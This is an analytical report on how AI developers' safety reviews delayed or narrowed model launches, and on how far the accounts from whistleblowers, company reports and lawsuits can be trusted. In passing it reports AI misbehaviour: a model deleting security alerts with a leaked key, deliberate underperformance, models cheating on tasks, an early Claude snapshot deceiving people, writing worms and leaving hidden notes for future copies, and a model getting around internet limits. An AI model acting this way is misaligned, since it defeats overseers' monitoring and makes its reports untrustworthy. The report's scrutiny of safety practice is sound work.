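The number of days alone is a poor measure of a review. A developer that releases a slightly better model every two months doesn't need to start from nothing each time, because staff who built tests for one model can run them on the next much faster. Outside testers also learn from earlier work. Both the British and American institutes had tried OpenAI's previous Codex models before they received GPT-5.3-Codex.

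The testers' skill matters too. OpenAI noticed that its better red-teaming groups found universal jailbreaks in less time, while weaker groups spent longer and found none. The 1,375 hours of searching produced about one complete jailbreak per 229 hours, while the UK institute needed about ten hours. Conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but ten hours of testing by a strong team may be more useful than weeks by a weak one.

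Some tests, however, take longer with more capable models. If a model is still finding new flaws in software after tens of hours, testers who stop after one hour will underestimate it. Surprising results also take time to investigate. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex set off alarms that should have stopped it. It then found a key left in a log, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI's staff had to work out what had happened, repair the test and run it again.

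Scores have also become harder to trust. METR reported in June 2025 that models were increasingly trying to cheat on its tasks, which can make them look more capable than they are. Apollo found the opposite problem in GPT-5.3-Codex, which sometimes deliberately gave poor answers to questions on subjects such as biology and chemistry. Testers therefore have to read what a model did as well as count its successes. Automated tools can help, but someone still has to decide what an odd result means.

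A very short test is still a warning sign, especially when the company fixed the launch date first. But it is more useful to know which version the testers had, whether they could fine-tune it, and whether their results arrived before the launch decision. Developers could make this easier to judge by publishing four dates for every launch: when outsiders received the near-final model, when they reported, when the reviewers met, and when the company chose the release date.

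## When has a safety review delayed or narrowed a launch?

The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026 because tests had shown that it could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for safety tests in 2025, but released it about three weeks later without reporting a result that would have blocked the release. In other cases, a company added protections, or briefly limited access as a precaution. GPT-4's seven-month wait is a weaker example because it had several possible causes.

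### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It held back the full model because it feared misuse, as Nolan recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). The company published the smallest of four versions first, then larger ones in steps, and the full model in November. Between releases it gathered evidence, including a Cornell University study that asked people how credible they found text from different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

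In March 2025 OpenAI published a new explanation of its caution in releasing GPT-2. It still said it had feared malicious uses, but added that it had treated such a weak system with "outsized caution" because it was preparing for a world in which human-level AI arrives in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the release, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that the idea of a sudden leap had played no part in the decision. He also wrote that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for doing so.

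Brundage was defending his own work, but the way OpenAI released GPT-2 supports him. OpenAI published four versions and studied the effects of each, much like the gradual approach it recommended in 2025. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI learned this partly by releasing it slowly. Brundage worried more that, under the new account, people would have to prove an imminent danger before OpenAI would hold back a model.

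Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company explained that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI, and that it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic was therefore worried about how competitors would react to a launch, a concern OpenAI called "acceleration risk" in its review of GPT-4. Anthropic did not report that a test had found Claude dangerous.

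Anthropic is the main source for this story, and it had announced no launch date from which to measure a delay. The company was only a year old and might also have lacked the staff and chips to serve the public. Still, waiting put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and won the attention that Anthropic might have had.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

On 31 March 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model within the year, its first since GPT-2, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers.

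OpenAI postponed the launch of its open-weight model twice and gave safety as the reason only the second time. In June, Altman said the company needed longer because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", as Tech.co reported in *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). He never explained the remark, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he wrote that OpenAI needed time to run additional safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He set no new date and said OpenAI did not know how long the work would take.

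The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes a post by Aidan Clark, who led the research, that gave the main reason for caution: "This one can't be deprecated", meaning withdrawn from use. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update because that model ran on servers under its control. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't watch how they use the model, close their accounts or replace their copies to fix a fault. Users can also train away the model's refusals.

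Before releasing an open-weight model, OpenAI's researchers trained it for misuse and measured how dangerous it became, because attackers could do the same after release. Eric Wallace and colleagues described this "malicious fine-tuning" in an August 2025 paper on the worst-case risks of open-weight models.

For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks related to making biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in an environment where it could write and run code. Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not greatly advance the state of the art. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model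 did not reach the High threshold in either area.

The method was a large improvement on testing refusals, and it addressed the criticism that OpenAI had run such tests only on older models. But the result is only an estimate of the worst case, because attackers may later find better training methods or combine the model with tools that OpenAI didn't try. The comparison with o3 also depends on whether OpenAI rated o3 correctly after reportedly short testing.

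OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent. OpenAI added training data on repairing failed laboratory procedures, wrote a new test of that skill, replaced an outdated virology test and tried stronger tools with the model. These changes made the misuse test more demanding, but they may not have changed the released model.

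OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025). The delay of about three weeks from the planned date was long enough for useful testing, but OpenAI did not say which tests it added after 11 July or whether any produced a worrying result. It is therefore unclear whether the review had found something in July or was simply unfinished.

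OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had introduced Kimi K2, a competing open-weight model, in the same week that Altman announced the second delay, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. OpenAI might have wanted to test its own model against Kimi K2, or improve it, before other people compared the two. It also launched GPT-5 two days after the open-weight model, so it may have planned the two launches together. Neither possibility rules out a real safety delay. Three weeks was long enough for several rounds of testing but too short to train a new large model from scratch.

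### Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot for scheming and advised Anthropic not to release it, even to its own staff. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived people at high rates when deception would help it reach a goal. The snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked.

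Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. The company said that the early snapshot had obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt too readily, partly because staff had accidentally left out training examples meant to prevent this, and that later training had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's advice concerned the early snapshot, so Anthropic did not overrule it by launching a later version in the way that Google reportedly overruled its reviewers on Bard. But Apollo's published findings do not show that the fix worked. A second Apollo test, on the final model, would have been much more convincing than Anthropic's own assurance.

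It is hard to say whether Apollo's warning changed the launch. Developers expect to find faults in early snapshots and keep training them, and Anthropic had found the same weakness in its own tests. The warning may have made the fix more urgent, but there is no known launch date that it pushed back.

Anthropic did change the terms of the launch because of a different risk, that the model might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For the first time, it applied a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included programs that check conversations and block help with such weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help a person with basic technical training make such a weapon.

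Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The company judged that this and other results were too close to the threshold to rule out the danger, so it used the protections without waiting for proof. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day without them.

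Anthropic's decision was cautious and may also have been convenient. Showing that a model is below a threshold can take months of expert work, but a company that already has the protections can turn them on and launch before the question is settled. OpenAI later used similar reasoning for GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic had its main protections ready, however, while the Midas Project accused OpenAI of lacking some of the protections it needed.

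### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited the launch of Claude Mythos Preview to a group of partners. Its *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, describes how the company decided this.

The model looked unusually capable during training, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff across the company use an early version. It had never held such a review before, and it wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. In the tests that followed, it found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers didn't yet know about ("zero-day" vulnerabilities), and it could do so without human help.

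Because of these findings, Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The company announced this six weeks after staff started using the model.

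The order of events makes this an unusually strong case. Anthropic says testing revealed a specific ability that worried it, and describes a restriction that fits the danger. *Claude Mythos*, thezvi's commentary on the card, contrasts the case with GPT-2. It says OpenAI acted in 2019 out of general caution about an unfamiliar technology, whereas Mythos would have given attackers working exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth". That wording goes further than Anthropic's own claim about major operating systems and browsers.

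However, Anthropic's written safety policy did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the card. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model, though it was quite uncertain. It rated the risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

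The footnote can be read as a criticism of the policy, whose rules didn't catch the danger that worried Anthropic most. A defender could answer that the policy deals with catastrophes and that a company also needs other grounds for withholding a product. Either way, the restriction depended on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, who could apparently have launched the model without breaking the policy. Another company with the same test results and rules might have launched the model.

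The 24-hour review is less impressive than the decision about the public launch, because one day of testing is unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but reported that it still took reckless actions on rare occasions and that some early versions had done so inside the company. Anthropic also found problems in its own safety processes only after staff had begun using the model. The review could catch an obviously dangerous model but offered little assurance beyond that.

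Limiting early access may be especially useful when a new model is much stronger than the last one. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan in 2025 that learning from gradual releases works best when each model differs only slightly from the one before. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most of its earlier releases, so experience with those models was a poor guide to what the public might do with the new one.

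How long the public had to wait depends on which model counts as comparable to Mythos Preview. By June 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the best publicly available model, though that doesn't prove it matched Mythos Preview at hacking. Anthropic still reserved a Mythos model with looser limits for its Glasswing partners, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals. On 13 October Google made Gemini 4 Argon, designed partly to find and confirm security flaws, widely available. Based on these dates, the public probably waited between two and six months after Anthropic's announcement for a comparable model.

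Developers also add filters and monitoring to the public versions of their models, so an ordinary customer may be unable to use a model for an attack it could otherwise carry out. A limited release can therefore give software makers time to repair flaws and the developer time to build safeguards for the public version. Anthropic said it would use its findings on Mythos Preview for both the release of later models and their safeguards.

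### Microsoft and Grok 4

A company that sells another developer's model can also run a safety review. Microsoft offers models from several developers to business customers through Azure AI Foundry. It added xAI's Grok 3 in time for its developer conference in May 2025 but was slower to add Grok 4.

Microsoft's security staff red-teamed Grok 4 throughout July and found serious problems, according to *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025). Microsoft then prepared a private preview for a few business customers instead of opening the model to all of them. Shortly before xAI launched Grok 4, the Grok chatbot had praised Hitler on X. By August, people were also complaining that Grok had produced sexual images of Taylor Swift without her consent.

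This account relies on unnamed sources and omits the red team's findings, so it is hard to tell how much the tests influenced Microsoft beyond the public scandals, which would have worried it anyway. A business customer whose chatbot praised Hitler would blame Microsoft as well as xAI. But protecting Microsoft's reputation and protecting its users both called for a slower launch with more testing.

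Rivalry is a less likely explanation. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI, which competes with xAI, and Musk was suing both Microsoft and OpenAI. But all of that was also true in May, when Microsoft welcomed Grok 3 and Musk appeared at its conference by video. By July, Grok's behaviour and the model itself had changed.

Microsoft made Grok 4 more widely available to Azure customers at the end of September 2025. Before then, people could already use the model through xAI's own services, so Microsoft's caution protected its own customers but had little effect on anyone else. It did provide a second review of a model that xAI had launched without publishing a safety report. Microsoft was also more careful with Grok 4 than it had been in its 2022 India test.

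### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google said it limited access to Gemini 4 Carbon for safety reasons. It announced the model on 28 October 2026, and *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls it Google's strongest so far. At first, only some cybersecurity teams could use it. Google said it would then add partners through its Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as a way for governments and trusted partners to use Google's cyber defence tools.

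KIberblick reports that Google called the rollout deliberately cautious. The company was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of new models and wanted to adjust its safeguards before a wide release. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, also quotes Google's plan to gather feedback and work on "guardrails" first. On its Fairwind page, Google warned that abilities that help defenders find flaws could be a threat in the wrong hands.

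Google's published test results make this concern reasonable. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Carbon scored 88.2 percent on a test of finding flaws in real software and 54.8 percent on a test of judging whether attackers could exploit them. Google ran these tests without the safeguards it planned for the public version, so they measured the model's abilities rather than what a customer could get from it.

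KIberblick lists the conditions for joining Fairwind as a background check, secure login, a record of all use and a ban on sharing access. Only a partner's own security staff could use the model. But the programme already had more than 650 partners, so this limited access could soon extend to thousands of people.

Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, 13 days after announcing it (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the new users more narrowly, as paying developers and businesses. Google had announced Argon on 30 September and also widened access to it 13 days later, on 13 October.

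The matching intervals suggest that Google followed a standard schedule. If its safeguards had needed different amounts of work, the two periods would probably have differed. A fixed period can still be a useful safety measure, because Google could extend it if partners or government testers reported something serious. But the short delay to Carbon's public release is weak evidence that the review found a problem.

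The example of Argon also shows how little time such a head start gives defenders to fix flaws before others find them. On 19 August, Wiz, a security company owned by Google, used Argon to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. KIberblick notes that this was nearly two months before Google opened the model to the public. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, eight days after the public release.

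### Publicity and computing power

Sceptics suspect that companies have motives other than safety for delaying or limiting a release. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release makes it sound powerful, and some critics called GPT-2's limited release a publicity stunt. Serving a large model to the public also takes many chips, so a company without enough of them could claim to be holding the model back for safety.

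| Launch | Supports the sceptics | Counts against them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI showed a demo to selected news outlets while it withheld the full model | Users ran the model themselves, so waiting saved OpenAI little computing power |
| First Claude | Serving the public would have taken chips from a small company's research | Anthropic explained the decision only in 2023, so it gained little publicity in 2022 |
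| OpenAI's open-weight model | Clark called the model "phenomenal" while announcing the delay | Users would run it on their own computers |
| Claude Opus 4 | Special protections suggested an especially powerful model | Anthropic sold it to the public at once, and the added filters used more computing power |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic announced a "striking leap" in a product that few could buy | It named a specific danger and gave the model to outsiders who could check the claim |
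| Grok 4 on Azure | Microsoft needed capacity for other models too | The story came from unnamed people and embarrassed a supplier |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google promoted the model's test results while most customers had to wait | It opened the model 13 days later at a temporary discount |

Publicity was probably a welcome side effect in several of these cases. In the post that limited access to Carbon, Google boasted of "the pace at which we’re pushing the frontier forward", Constantin reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026). But a company can enjoy the headlines and still sincerely worry about a model. Its worry is more credible if it gave up something valuable and if its restriction suited the danger it described. The evidence for GPT-2 is weak on the second point because OpenAI had no test showing that the model would cause serious harm. The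 evidence for Mythos Preview is strong on both because Anthropic gave up sales to the public and offered the model to the people best placed to repair the flaws it found.

Saving computing power is a plausible motive only when the developer has to run the model for its customers, so it can't explain the delay to OpenAI's open-weight model. It doesn't fit Carbon well either, since a company short of chips would be unlikely to have offered a discount that attracted more use.

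The argument is strongest for Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it withheld general access "largely" because of the model's cybersecurity skills, so it may have had other reasons too. According to thezvi, Anthropic's next top public model, Claude Fable 5, was slower and more expensive than the older Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic's strongest models may well have been costly to run. But Anthropic still sold Fable 5 to the public, at a higher price. If computing power had been its only concern, it could have done the same with Mythos Preview in April, or limited how much each customer used.

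## What do these accounts rest on, and how far can they be trusted?

The most reliable claims about these launches are those a company confirmed even though they embarrassed it, such as Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India and the single week of final tests on GPT-4o. Claims about what executives knew or intended are weaker, because most come from people who had fallen out with Sam Altman or from lawyers suing OpenAI. The known cases also can't be used to estimate how often safety reviews work, since the public hears mainly about failures and about restraint that a company chose to announce.

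### What each kind of source can establish

| Source | What it can establish | What the author may gain | An error or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Test scores, and faults the company admits | Trust from customers and regulators | OpenAI gave both six and eight months for GPT-4's safety work |
| Unnamed staff | That something happened, and how colleagues reacted | Influence over a dispute without risk to a job | Accounts differ on whether Jen Gennai deleted the advice against launching Bard or only overruled it |
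| Named former staff | What they saw before they left | Attention, or support for a new venture | The Washington Post quoted William Saunders in its story on the GPT-4o tests, though he had left OpenAI before them |
| Sworn testimony | What a witness will repeat when lying is a crime | Help for one side, or for the witness's reputation | Tasha McCauley accepted a lawyer's figure of three GPT-4 features without describing them |
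| Internal documents | What people wrote at the time | Whoever selects them can leave some out | Ilya Sutskever gathered his screenshots to support a case against Altman |
| Official letters | What officials asked, and what a company had conceded by then | Political credit | Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan quoted an open letter as containing words it doesn't contain |

Company reports are most useful where they include admissions against the company's interest, which are probably true. OpenAI had no commercial reason to write that it lacked a robust test of GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy, and Anthropic had none to publish Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. A company's explanation of why it moved a launch deserves less trust, because giving it doesn't hurt the company and outsiders usually can't check it.

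An unnamed source can have more direct knowledge than a named one. Daniel Kokotajlo spoke about the India test under his own name, but he was repeating what colleagues believed. The unnamed member of OpenAI's preparedness team who talked to the Washington Post had helped plan the GPT-4o tests.

The misquotation in the table comes from a letter that Senator Warren's office published in August 2024. In it, Warren and Trahan told Altman that OpenAI employees had said in an open letter that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The open letter, which thezvi reprinted in full, does not contain that sentence and makes no specific accusation against OpenAI. The words closely match a statement Kokotajlo made in his own name on the same day. Warren and Trahan cited the New York Times, not the open letter. The error is small, but it shows that a letter from Congress may be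 no more reliable than the newspaper article it cites.

### A denial that didn't last

Microsoft's changing answer about India shows how easily a sensible reader can misjudge these sources. On 4 June 2024, Platformer warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" from OpenAI's whistleblowers would probably be disappointed. It called Kokotajlo's remark about Bing his "sole specific complaint" and added that Microsoft denied it. This was a fair summary of that day's evidence, because Kokotajlo's claim was second-hand, while Microsoft ran Bing and could look up which model it had used.

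By early August, Microsoft had admitted the test. Its earlier denial had looked strong because the company could check, but nobody outside knew whether it had. Kokotajlo's cautious wording had made his claim look weak, though he was probably just being honest about what he knew. Readers would have done better to treat the claim as unresolved than to accept the denial.

Microsoft's denial was specific enough for reporters to disprove, but OpenAI's comment on the same article, that it was proud of its safety record, contained nothing they could check. Microsoft's reversal supports only the claim about India, so the group's broader charge that OpenAI was racing recklessly needs separate evidence.

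### What OpenAI's staff risked by talking

People who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes exit agreements that permanently barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. AIWI repeats an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing about a launch had no concerns or was keeping quiet because of an agreement.

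Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024, although he understood that he would lose his equity in 60 days. The equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He confirmed the refusal in an online comment on 11 May, and on 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication, and the next day Altman wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. OpenAI then removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and told former staff that it would release them from it. Altman said he hadn't known about the equity provisions. Vox later reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known about them and approved them.

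Some of the releases from these agreements were incomplete. William Saunders noted that in its emails to some former staff, OpenAI wrote only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. OpenAI released Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on revealing that it had existed. He wrote to OpenAI for permission to mention it, and the company agreed.

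The exit agreements were probably not the main reason for silence, either. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR after leaving OpenAI, had signed one and wrote that the threat of financial penalties never affected her decisions. She thought other pressures were stronger:

- Confidentiality agreements cover anything an employee observed inside the company.
- A company can be less willing to work with its critics, or can make life harder for their colleagues.
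- Researchers want people to see them as neutral experts and not as campaigners.

Her list matters for judging outside testers as well as former staff. METR depends on developers for access to their models, so it has a reason to word its criticism carefully even when no contract forbids criticism. OpenAI's retreat left the confidentiality agreements in place, and Kokotajlo said he was still bound by one from when he joined.

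### The open letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name, and he wrote that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about.

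The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to set up an anonymous way of reporting risks to the board and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who disclosed confidential information after other channels had failed. They said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A company that launched a model without a safety review in 2022, for example, had broken its own rule but not necessarily any law.

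The letter is weak evidence about launches because the signatories didn't describe any. It is better evidence that OpenAI's staff feared the consequences of speaking. In a separate statement, Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, praised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but warned that the teams applying it might have little recourse if the company gave them too little time. Five weeks later, the Washington Post published its story about the week of GPT-4o tests. Hilton may have heard about that week from former colleagues, or he may have noticed that the framework set no minimum time.

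Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, objected that the fourth request would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they thought it right. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting such people to sensitive meetings. If so, protecting disclosure could make reviews worse, because reviewers would learn less. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch. Her example shows that colleagues can still trust someone who might delay a launch, at least if they think her reasonable. But it involved objections raised inside the company, and Achiam was worried about disclosures outside it.

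### David Robinson and Jacob Coxon

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in 2026 bears directly on how to read the company's system cards. In three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believed was needed.

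Robinson blamed "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control, according to iFeng's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). His examples of failure, such as the attack on Hugging Face, came from testing and training. In a later case, a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down, although it was designed to do so.

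He criticizes how OpenAI works but doesn't say that its safety reports were false, though he oversaw a dozen of them and would be well placed to make that accusation. His essay is therefore more a reason to doubt that the reviews were careful enough than to doubt the published scores.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The Next Web's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) noted that OpenAI had dropped its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, which gives the claim some support. The company also said it was tightening security in its testing systems and working more with outside testers.

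Some readers dismissed Robinson's essay because people who leave AI companies are often already rich, and iFeng quotes one reader who wanted such authors to disclose their shares. Disclosure would be useful, but these readers misjudge the incentive, because a former employee who still owns OpenAI shares loses money if the public stops trusting the company.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it inadequate for the pressure it was under. His complaint was about the race to build stronger systems, so it provides little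 evidence about the review of any particular model. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was giving a personal view when he agreed with Coxon about the danger and wrote that he believed the company "is trying its best".

### Evidence from a rival's lawsuit

Without Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which the court could order witnesses to answer, the public would know much less about OpenAI's reviews. In November 2025, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, declined to tell Fortune whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, saying its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified that it had twice formally requested a delay.

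Musk had his own reasons for suing. He had founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers chose witnesses who helped his case, and had no reason to look for an employee who remembered a review that went well. On 7 May the jury heard from Rosie Campbell, McCauley and the nonprofit expert David Schizer, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that each suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

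Miller (2026) reported in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that the jury also heard several witnesses, including Achiam, dispute the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. But these witnesses were answering accusations Musk had chosen, so any launch that neither side found useful did not come up at the trial.

The judge also limited what an expert could say about the risk of human extinction (Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues, *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony*). She refused to admit messages from Musk that OpenAI offered to show he was attacking a competitor, because its lawyers should have produced them while he was testifying (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). After losing, Musk said he would appeal, but appeal courts normally work from the existing record, so an appeal is unlikely to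 bring new testimony about launches.

Some of Altman's critics now compete with him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) points out that Sutskever and Dario Amodei, whose memos the *New Yorker* drew on, left to found AI companies, and Mira Murati did the same. Sutskever and Murati had complained about Altman while they still worked for him, so rivalry can't fully explain what they wrote then, though it could have influenced what they said in 2025 and 2026. Amodei's notes can't settle anything about these launches, because he left before GPT-4 existed.

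### The launches nobody hears about

The known cases can't be used to estimate how often safety review succeeds or fails, because some outcomes are more likely to become public than others. An employee who thinks a review failed may call a reporter, and a company that holds a model back for safety may publish a post about it. But nobody has much reason to tell the public when testers find nothing serious, or when they find a fault that engineers fix before the launch.

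Suppose a company launches 40 models, skips one review and delays four other launches for safety. If the skipped review leaks and the company announces one of the delays, outsiders will count one failure and one success. They will know nothing about the other 38 launches, including three delays that would have counted in the company's favour. This happens in practice too. Kolter did not disclose that his committee had requested two delays until he testified.

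The timing of complaints also makes these accounts less reliable. Warren and Trahan observed that OpenAI's employees seemed to have raised concerns publicly only after a product came out. A tester whose warning leads to a fix has little reason to complain, so effective reviews are especially likely to go unnoticed.

Robinson's 12 launches offer a partial denominator for one company. Each had a safety report, so people can count how many later caused a dispute, though that would measure disputes rather than failures. Even OpenAI's oversight committee depends on the company for much of what it knows. OpenAI says its leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases.

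The published cases also make OpenAI look worse relative to some competitors than the evidence justifies. It has had more public resignations than most, a trial that exposed its internal messages, and years of close attention from reporters. AIWI reports that in January 2026 OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had not publicly disclosed whether staff bound by confidentiality agreements could report safety concerns. If few leaks come from one of these three companies, its reviews may be good, or its staff may be afraid to talk.

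### Where the main claims stand

| Claim | First source | Independent confirmation | Company's position | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) approved it | Kokotajlo, in the New York Times, June 2024 | Campbell's testimony | Microsoft denied it, then admitted it | Established; dates and number of users unknown |
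| Altman told directors the DSB had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one | Keach Hagey's book, 2025 | McCauley's deposition, in part | Altman says he is honest; no detailed reply known | Probable; his intention unproven |
| Altman wrongly said lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review | Hagey's book, 2025 | Murati's testimony, though she may also be the book's source | The same | Probable; his intention unproven |
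| OpenAI ran GPT-4o's final catastrophic-risk tests in one week | Washington Post, July 2024 | A member of OpenAI's preparedness team | OpenAI says it cut no corners | Established; whether a week was enough is disputed |
| Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google | The Raine family's lawsuit, 2025 | None | OpenAI is defending the lawsuits | Unproven |
| A manager removed the reviewers' advice against launching Bard | Unnamed staff, April 2023 | Two news outlets, perhaps with the same sources | Gennai says she corrected assumptions and added risks | Probable; the documents are private |
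| Staff had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update before its launch | OpenAI, May 2025 | New York Times interviews | OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | Established; how specific the doubts were is disputed |
| Testers had only days with o3 | Financial Times, April 2025 | METR called its own time "relatively short" | OpenAI says it balanced speed and thoroughness | Probable; exact times unknown |
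| GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards that OpenAI's rules required | The Midas Project, February 2026 | Other readers of the same documents | OpenAI says the rules didn't require them | The facts are mostly agreed; the meaning of the rule is disputed |
| Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | Anthropic, April 2026 | None for the reason | This is the company's own claim | The restriction is certain; the reason is credible |

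### Which records would settle the open claims?

Most of the open questions are about dates and wording, so ordinary office records could answer them.

| Record | What it would settle | How someone could get it |
|---|---|---|
| The DSB's dated decisions | When it approved GPT-4, the three features and GPT-4 Turbo | A court order or a congressional subpoena |
| OpenAI's board minutes from 2022 and 2023 | What Altman told the directors | The same |
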